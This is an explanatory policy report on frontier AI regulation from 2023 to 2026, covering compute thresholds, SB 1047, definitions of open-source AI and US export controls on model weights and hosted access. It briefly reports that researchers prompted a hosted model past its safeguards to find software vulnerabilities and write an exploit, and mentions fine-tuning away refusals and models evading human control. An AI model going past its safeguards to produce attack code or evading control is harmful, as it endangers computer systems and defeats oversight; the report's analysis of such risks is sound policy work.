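The order's examples of such tasks closely resemble those of Anderljung and colleagues: making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities. This made sense for downloadable models, whose users can remove the safeguards, but it also applied to hosted models.

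A company could not easily tell whether its model met this definition. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to specify technical conditions for the reporting duties and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer had used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA.

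The definition still referred to danger, but for the time being reporting duties depended on a number. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the best models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have been a significant step into the unknown. The threshold therefore covered no existing general-purpose model. Under the interim rule, a general-purpose model below 10^26 had no reporting duties. The paper contrasts this with the EU's approach, which lets the European Commission put a model below 10^25 in the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities.

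The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and it does not fit the order's definition very well. A model trained mostly on DNA sequences has hardly been trained on broad data, and it may well have fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The interim rule seems to have covered the kind of narrow but dangerous model that Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws.

The duties were fairly light. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. They did not need permission to train or release a model. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

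President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order relies on classified tests of cyber capability to identify a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required much more than reports. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly independent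 audit.

The bill's definition of a covered model changed in the legislature. The version the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough operations to perform about as well as such a model would have in 2024. The final version covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began.

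*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains why this mattered. The performance test would have kept the law from covering too few models as algorithms improved. The cost test instead kept it from covering too many as computing got cheaper. The cost test made no difference at first, because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But if prices had halved, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might have cost only about $75 million and fallen outside the law. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

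The bill also covered cases where one company fine-tuned another's covered model. If the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model, and its maker took on all the duties of a developer. Otherwise, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not cause critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies.

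Fine-tuned copies counted as derivatives only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million, enough at the time to buy very roughly 10^25 operations. Read literally, this wording excluded nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, including a cheap run to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. It may have been a drafting mistake, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Developers would still have had to test whether modifications could make their models dangerous.

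The "full shutdown" duty was narrower than its name suggests. It required a developer to be able to stop training the model and running any copies and derivatives it controlled. After the developer released the weights, the duty did not cover copies on other people's computers, because the developer did not control them. The developer of an open-weight model still had to judge, before release, whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk.

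### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether a law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

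The first objection is that the bill covered too little, and the second is that it covered too much. A lower threshold for specialised models, like the one for biological data in Biden's order, could have partly answered the first objection, but SB 1047 had no such threshold. The second is a disagreement about what to regulate. Newsom's concern about critical decisions and sensitive data fits a hiring tool or a medical system better than it fits the bill's critical harms, because someone can ask for help with a weapon in an ordinary chat window. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers build unsafe systems, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with them.

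Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and said that a state law might be justified if it was based on evidence. Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in the same year. They agreed with critics that compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They therefore proposed using it only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination. A model above the threshold would have to be reported and tested, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed.

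Such a filter has to be cheap and usable early, which rules out some better measures of risk. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Compute is also hard to game, since a developer who cuts it to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler were partly answering Sara Hooker, who had been on the 2023 team but argued in 2024 that compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds might soon be obsolete.

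By this standard, Biden's order used its threshold well, because crossing it mainly meant giving the government information. Heim and Koessler thought the EU's rules mostly fitted too. SB 1047 is a harder case because its ban on release depended on an assessment of the particular model, as they would have wanted, but its requirements for a shutdown capability and yearly audits applied to every covered model. Heim and Koessler accepted precautions based on compute alone only if developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. An earlier draft of the bill had a "limited duty exemption" for models that a developer could show lacked hazardous capabilities. A California State Assembly committee proposed removing it, and the final bill omitted it.

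The threshold also needs updating, and Heim and Koessler found reasons to move it in both directions. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the regulator should raise it if tests show that the models just above it are harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in many small companies. Heim and Koessler suggested adding other measures as compute became a worse guide, such as capability tests to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used.

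## From "open source" to grades of openness, 2023 to 2026

Compute thresholds classify a model by how much computing its developer used to train it. Governments and other bodies also tried to classify models by what the developer gave away, and many borrowed the term "open source" from software. The term fitted AI badly, and by 2026 there were several competing definitions of an open model.

### What the term meant for software

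Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read and change. A compiler turns this code into a file that a computer can run but people can barely read. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes how companies such as Microsoft and Oracle built their businesses on controlling the source code and licensing only the runnable file. A "free software" movement formed in opposition in the 1980s, around the programmer Richard Stallman. The term "open source" dates from 1998. It was coined partly because newcomers thought that "free" referred to the price, according to *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a post by the software analyst firm RedMonk.

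The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the standard definition of "open source". Anyone may use, change and redistribute an open source program, and the licence may not discriminate against any group of people or field of work. The developer must also supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Otherwise a developer could permit changes to a program while withholding the only practical means of making them.

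An AI model has no obvious equivalent of source code, because nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads code. Some people therefore compare the weights to a program's executable file, and the training data and training code to its source code. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, describes this analogy. On this view, a developer who publishes only the weights has kept the source secret.

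But a program's runnable file is harder to change than a model's weights, which someone can fine-tune on new examples without having the original training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, from its source code, while even a model's own developers find it hard to repeat a training run and get the same result.

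It is also unclear what a licence for weights covers. A licence normally gives permission to use something that the licensor owns, such as the copyright in a program. As inno3 explains, weights do not clearly belong to any established legal category. They are not quite code, and European copyright law requires a work to express its author's personality, which weights hardly do. If nobody owns any rights in the weights, a licence might bind only the people who agreed to it, not someone who got a copy from a friend.

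### The dispute over Llama

In 2023 Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 2 and called it open source. The Open Source Initiative objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the licence limited commercial use for some companies and banned certain uses for everyone. The initiative opposes even well-meant bans on particular uses because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets.

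Meta went on calling the models open source, and later versions kept the restrictions and added new ones. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and the policies that go with it contain four that matter here:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse.
- Users must obey an acceptable use policy. Among other things, it prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, such as a city's electricity grid.
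- Anyone who uses Llama to train another model and distributes the result must put "Llama" at the start of its name.
- Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, people living in the EU and companies based there receive no rights to the multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text.

Meta attributed the European restriction to "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. Europeans can use products that contain the model, so the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* overstates the restriction when it describes newer Llama licences as excluding everyone in the EU from using the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that an American company can have its European staff build such a product and can sell it in Europe, while a European company cannot build one.

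The same page includes the question "Are Llama models open source?" Meta does not answer yes or no, but describes the licence as a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse.

The label "open source" was accurate enough for a student who wanted a free model to experiment with, but false for a company that ran a power grid or had a billion users. The Open Source Initiative calls this use of the label "open washing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are. The practice had no direct legal effect in 2023, but the EU was by then negotiating a law that would set lighter duties for open source models.

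### "Widely available" weights

The US Department of Commerce avoided the problem by focusing on weights. Biden's 2023 executive order had asked it for a report on dual-use foundation models whose weights were "widely available". The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. The report treats a model's weights as widely available if the developer has released them to the public, by download or otherwise. The licence and the availability of the code or data make no difference.

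NTIA chose this test because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, whatever the licence. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single company controls.

The report tries to isolate the "marginal" risk of releasing weights, meaning the risk that the release adds to what already exists. To count as marginal, a risk has to meet three conditions:

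1. It is greater when the weights are public than when a similar model is available only as a hosted service.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that developers have already released. This condition matters mainly for policies that would restrict new releases.

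Suppose a downloadable model can give instructions for making a certain poison. The risk fails the first condition if hosted models give the same instructions just as readily, the second if a search engine finds them, and the third if last year's downloadable models could already give them.

A weakness of the third condition is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could add up to a large risk without any one step looking serious. NTIA partly anticipated this when it warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

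NTIA concluded that the evidence in July 2024 was not enough to justify restricting the release of model weights, or to rule out doing so later. It advised the government not to restrict releases for the time being, but to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access. The best hosted models would serve as one early warning, because open models were likely to have similar abilities within months or years.

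According to the report, restricting weights would hamper safety research, might push developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries allowed the same releases. Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech.

NTIA acknowledged that the monitoring plan had problems too. The government lacked the capacity to carry it out. Researchers also mostly studied models that were already public, so the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release. And because the report covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, it left out the much smaller image generators that people were using to make sexual images of children.

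### The Open Source AI Definition

While NTIA avoided the term "open source", the Open Source Initiative tried to rescue it. Its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must provide

- the weights and any other parameters,
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data, and
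- "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must describe all of the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list where to get any data that is public or for sale. The same requirements apply to anything called "open source weights", so a developer who publishes only a file of weights cannot use that term either.

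The definition does not require developers to provide all of the data itself, which drew strong criticism. According to inno3, the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, and the free software advocate Bradley Kuhn thought this omission left the freedoms without substance. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, objects on scientific grounds that without the data, researchers can build something that works similarly but cannot replicate the original.

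The Open Source Initiative replies that developers often have the right to train on data but not to share it. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and a book may be in the public domain in one country but not in another. If the definition required developers to publish all their training data, open source AI would be confined to a tiny niche. A good description of the data is still useful, because another hospital could use it to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients' records. The volunteers who helped write the definition also found that people who want to modify a model need the training and data-processing code more than the data.

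This answer works well for modifying a model but less well for studying one. The initiative accepts that training data is important for study, which is one of the four freedoms. It is also not entirely clear how much data a developer can hold back. The definition requires a list of the public data, while the initiative's answers to questions include "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer must provide.

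Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Five passed, including Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Llama 2, Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok failed because of missing components, unsuitable licences or both. Atkinson complains that the initiative's approach to data allows companies such as Meta to claim open source status while keeping their data secret. Meta did claim that status, but the definition does not support the claim.

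### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two exemptions for "free and open-source" AI. The first, in Article 2(12), covers AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited by the Act, or subject to its transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic media. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) calls the Act's exemptions very limited in scope.

The second exemption, in Article 53(2), covers general-purpose models. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it. A provider that meets these conditions does not have to keep technical documentation or inform companies that build on its model, but it must still meet the duties on copyright and training content.

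Atkinson thinks the exemption also frees open source providers from telling people that they are talking to an AI and from marking synthetic images. This seems to be a mistake, since those duties are in the transparency rules that Article 2(12) leaves in force.

Critics object that the Act never defines a free and open-source licence. Kazeeva fears that this encourages developers to build "openish" systems, and inno3 warns that companies will formally meet the licence condition and keep everything else secret. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 partly address this. They exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that restrict companies with more than a certain number of users, as Llama's does above 700 million.

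The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, for example by charging for access or demanding personal data in return. Putting the model on a public site such as Hugging Face does not count as making money from it.

A model with systemic risk does not qualify for the exemption, however open it is, so its developer gains no relief from these duties by publishing the weights. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the exemption "stops exactly where frontier models start", using "frontier" in its ordinary sense.

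The EU's AI Act requires much less openness than the Open Source Initiative's definition, since the Act doesn't require developers to release the training code or a detailed account of the data. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act but fail the initiative's definition.

### The G7's four grades

The G7 (2026), a group of seven large democracies, proposed four labels in place of one. Its digital and technology ministers published the *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* in Paris on 29 May. All four grades require the developer to release the weights free of charge, together with the code needed to run them. From the most open to the least, they are:

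- **Open source AI with open data.** The developer also releases the training code and all of the training data, and everything is under an open source licence.
- **Open source AI.** The requirements are the same, except that detailed information can replace any data that is legally or technically impossible to share.
- **Open weights AI.** The weights and the code for running them are under an open source licence. The developer can keep the training code and data secret.
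- **Weights available AI.** The licence restricts how people may use the model, for instance by purpose, by country or for commercial use.

"Open weights" is narrower here than in ordinary use, where it covers any model with downloadable weights, including Llama. The second grade is close to the Open Source Initiative's definition, and the ministers thanked the Initiative for its help with the text. The G7 wording is clearer about data, since a developer can withhold data only if sharing it is impossible. It is less clear about the replacement information, which "must should include" certain details.

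The text is a "non-binding reference" that does not affect national or international law, and the EU exemption keeps its own wording. The ministers ask anyone who calls an AI model "open" to state which parts are available and with what restrictions. When Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, SiliconANGLE still called it "open-source" in the headline *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

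RedMonk applied the grades to 68 models it considered relevant to the market. Twenty-eight were closed. Of the other 40, half were open weights AI and half were weights available AI, so none reached the top two grades. OLMo and Pythia come with their data and code, but RedMonk left them out because they were not competitive enough. RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the usual term for AI and "open source" to go back to describing code, and it welcomes this.

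### Four releases compared

The table applies the definitions to four models. The NTIA column shows only whether a model's weights are public. To count as a dual-use foundation model, a model would also have to be large enough and good enough at dangerous tasks.

| Release and licence | Weights widely available (NTIA)? | Open source (Open Source Initiative)? | EU exemption for models? | G7 grade | Result for the developer |
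|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Ai2; Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open source AI with open data | Excused from the EU's documentation duties |
| Muse Glimmer, Meta, August 2026; Apache 2.0 | Yes | No, weights alone are not enough | Probably | Open weights AI | Probably excused from the same duties |
| Muse Spark Open, Meta, October 2026; "open-weight" | Yes | No, weights alone are not enough | Only with a qualifying licence and no systemic risk | Open weights AI or weights available AI, depending on the licence | All the EU duties apply if it has systemic risk |
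| Llama 4, Meta, April 2025; Llama 4 Community License | Yes | No | No | Weights available AI | No relief from the documentation duties |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open source licence with no restrictions on use. OLMo's place in the top grade is debatable, because Ai2 publishes its datasets under a licence that covers the collection but not the copyright in each text. Atkinson points out that many of the authors never agreed to let anyone copy their work.

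Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, according to Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*. With the formula 6 × N × D, and assuming that the model uses all its weights for every token, its training would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations at about 56 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 30 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^13

That would be an unusually large amount of text for a model this size, so Muse Glimmer is probably below the threshold and eligible for the exemption.

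Muse Spark Open is harder to classify. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Its training would reach 10^25 operations at about 40 trillion tokens, not far above the 36 trillion used to train the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The term "open-weight" does not determine its G7 grade either, because people ordinarily use it for models under any licence.

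Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Muse Wonder therefore meets none of these definitions.

Of the standards in the table, only the EU's has direct legal consequences. NTIA's advice would have led at most to monitoring of the four models listed. The Open Source Initiative and the G7 have no power to impose duties, so their definitions affect only what a developer can credibly call its model.

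### What a licence can control

All four models have the same answer in the NTIA column, the one that matters most for misuse. A criminal who wants help with malware can download either Llama 4 or OLMo. Llama's licence forbids such use, but that will do little to deter someone already willing to break the criminal law. NTIA notes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce, and cites a case where Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details.

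Licences do influence people who obey them. A start-up in Berlin needs to know whether it can build a product on a model, and a large competitor of Meta needs to know whether it must ask Meta for permission. Definitions based on licences work well for these questions of competition and reuse, and a government could sensibly use one to decide which models to subsidise or buy.

The same definitions work badly in a rule against misuse. A law restricting the release of dangerous "open source" models would not cover Llama 4, and other developers could avoid it by adding one restriction to their licences. In the 2026 dispute over prohibiting open-weight models, a definition based on licences would have left out half of the downloadable models in RedMonk's sample.

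An exemption from safety rules for "open source" models could be worse, because it would favour the models developers are least able to control after release. The EU avoids this by excluding models with systemic risk from its exemption.

For privacy and copyright, the training data matters more than the weights or the licence. Ai2 can delete someone's personal information from its own copy of a dataset, but not from copies other people have downloaded. A model in the G7's highest grade can therefore pose the greatest privacy risk, even though it is the easiest to study. This supports Nobel and colleagues' view that policymakers should consider the openness of each component separately, because a single scale from closed to open hides these trade-offs.

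### Whether open models should be exempt

Supporters of exemptions argue that open models give the public something in return. According to NTIA, they let universities and small companies do work that only a few large developers could otherwise afford, and they let a hospital or a bank use AI without sending its data to anyone. Researchers benefit in other ways, which Atkinson also acknowledges:

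- A downloaded copy stays the same for the whole of a study.
- The provider of a hosted model may train on a researcher's test questions, which spoils the test.
- With the weights, researchers can examine what happens inside the model.

Paperwork is also a greater burden for a small project that gives its model away than for a company that sells one. During the negotiations over the AI Act, a coalition that included GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI described models like EleutherAI's as "first and foremost research artifacts".

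Atkinson worked as a lawyer at Ai2 until January 2025 and now teaches at the University of Texas. He thinks the same rules should apply to open and closed models, and he rejects the link between openness and research. People have downloaded Llama more than a billion times, and few of them can have been doing research. A developer who cared only about research could choose a research-only licence.

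He also describes a loophole in some privacy laws, which make exceptions for research or for non-profit organisations. If a non-profit uses such an exception to collect data and then publishes it for any use, a company can download data it could not lawfully have collected itself.

Atkinson would exempt only institutions that meet four conditions:

1. They are non-profit.
2. They mainly do scientific research and do not develop products.
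3. They release their work for non-commercial use only, under licences that require others to share their own versions on the same terms.
4. They give access only to verified researchers.

Others could ask "an appropriate democratic body" for an exemption. None of the four releases in the table would qualify, because anyone can download them. The proposal is in effect a research exemption, and a model that met its conditions would not be open under any definition in the table. It would close the loophole, but it would also remove most of the benefits that supporters of openness want for small companies, hospitals and independent researchers.

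Much of Atkinson's evidence concerns copyright and privacy. It counts strongly against a general exemption, but less against the one in the AI Act, which leaves the copyright duties in place. The Act's exemption is easier to criticise for excusing providers from documenting how they trained and tested a model, which nobody can work out from the weights alone. A company that builds a product on an open model needs this information as much as one that builds on a closed model.

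A legislature could fix this by limiting the exemption to models that meet the G7's definition of open source AI, whose developers already publish their training code and either their data or a detailed description of it. Judging by RedMonk's sample, hardly any of the leading models would then qualify, unless the exemption persuaded their developers to publish more.

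## Controlling weights or controlling access, 2025 to 2026

The grades of openness describe models whose developers have chosen to publish something. The US government has also twice used export law to try to control who could get models that developers kept to themselves. In January 2025 it restricted the movement of weights, and in June 2026 it restricted the use of two hosted models whose weights were never public.

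### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from the last days of the Biden administration, put certain model weights on the list of items that need an export licence. Weights needed a licence only if the model was above two lines:

- The fixed line was 10^26 training operations, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.
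- The moving line depended on the most advanced model that anyone had published. It was the number of operations needed to train a model that scored as well as that one on a range of widely used benchmarks.

If the best published model was as capable as one that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train, a private model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be above the fixed line but below the moving one, so its developer could export the weights without a licence. Exporting the weights of one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations would require a licence. Each time someone published a better model, the moving line could rise, or "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it. The rule did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese developer could have freed an American company's weights from control by releasing a strong enough model.

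The moving line was hard to apply because it depended on an estimate of the operations needed to reach a level of capability, and that estimate changes as algorithms improve. A company could make the estimate itself or ask the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify its model. Kumar and Manning counted about two publicly available models above 10^26 in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. They did not model the moving line, which would have exempted some of those models from the rule.

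Published weights needed no licence. American export regulations have long made an exception for widely available software, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links that exception to the constitutional protection of free access to information. The exception also made practical sense, because a licence cannot stop a foreign buyer from getting a file that anyone can download. The rule's security guidelines also said they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in Brazil could therefore have published them online without one.

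The licence requirement applied worldwide to private weights above both lines. Companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could move weights among most countries without applying for a licence, as long as they kept the weights in data centres that met the security guidelines. The department would normally refuse applications for recipients based anywhere else. The rule made an exception for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the allied group, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could work with the weights.

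Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply. Days before that period ended in May 2025, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Whether the rule was rescinded or only left unenforced, no exporter had to apply for a licence under the provision on weights.

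### Using a model without moving it

Even in force, the rule would have left a large gap. A company in India could not normally have received controlled weights, but it could have sent questions to the same model on a server in Virginia and used the answers. The department knew this, and its guidelines for approved data centres allowed them to offer access through an API unless the United States put equivalent restrictions on computers in the country.

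The gap comes from the meaning of "export". In American law, a company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export", because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. Someone who uses a hosted model gets neither the weights nor the code.

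BIS had taken this view of cloud software for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied heavily on these opinions, according to Mayer Brown, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

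Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items that fall under the export regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that BIS lacked this power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency may already have.

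### The order of June 2026

BIS acted without waiting for the bill. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

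The letter required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, including deemed exports, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees in San Francisco, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes US lawful permanent residents but includes companies incorporated abroad.

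The word "access" comes mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described an order to suspend "all access" by foreign nationals. The letter itself, as the Harvard Law Review essay quotes it, concerned "sending or taking" the models abroad and the "release of the model" to a foreign national. These are the ordinary terms of export law, and they cover access only if giving someone an answer from a model counts as releasing the model. BIS had previously taken the opposite view of cloud software.

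Lutnick relied on two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert said the department had never used it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can do this by letter, with immediate effect and without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. But the regulation applies only to particular countries, and the order also covered civilians in countries such as Canada.

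Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that such an order might control:

| Object of control | Whom it would affect | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never receive the weights | Smallest, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who get such outputs | The government would have to show that the outputs are "information necessary" to develop or use some other controlled item |
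| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Largest, because export law has not usually treated remote use as an export |

The order makes most sense as the third kind. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter named the two models but did not specify any outputs or the controlled items they might help someone develop.

The government could argue that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory with access can train its own model by distillation. The essay replies by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled person can work backwards from a runnable program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude runnable programs from deemed exports. The comparison is helpful but inexact. Distillation can work with few examples, so it may take much less labour than reconstructing a program. But it produces a new model that imitates some of the original's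 abilities, without transferring the original weights.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If Anthropic was right, the order restricted access to an ability that foreigners could easily get elsewhere. Four members of the House made a similar point in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asking whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

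Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June with a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). This letter did use the word "access". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's decision to "permit certain trusted partners to access" the model. On the same day, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without an export order.

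On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored access the next day. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued a week earlier, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. The members of Congress had also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

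The withdrawal ended the restriction on these two models, but the department did not give up its broad reading of "export". Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI through the cloud, especially one that sells tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

### Which tools work for which models

The choice between weights and access also determines which tools a government can use. Most of the tools below require an intermediary between the user and the model.

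| Tool | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider can check customers, though some will evade the check | A website can check people before a download, but they can pass the file on |
| Logging | The provider can record every request | The developer cannot see requests on other people's computers |
| Rate limits | The provider can limit how much each customer uses | No effect on someone who runs a copy |
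| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off for everyone | The developer can remove its own download page, but existing copies still work |
| Patching | The provider can add a filter or replace the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
| Pre-release testing | Useful, and the provider can still fix problems found later | Useful mainly before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards |
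| Security rules for stored weights | Useful for as long as the weights stay private | Useful only before release |

"Downloadable" here means a person runs their own copy. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can log requests and check identities as any other provider can, but its customers can avoid these controls by downloading the model and running it themselves.

The June order showed how weak identity checks can be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that providers do not ask for nationality at registration, that users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and that an American could forward the answers to a foreigner. Providers could demand passports, but that would not stop Americans from forwarding answers.

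A rule about access is also hard for the provider's customers to follow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might send requests to the two models. A foreign employee who had never opened Anthropic's website might still be using one of the models through their employer's coding software. A rule about weights avoids this problem because few people handle the weights.

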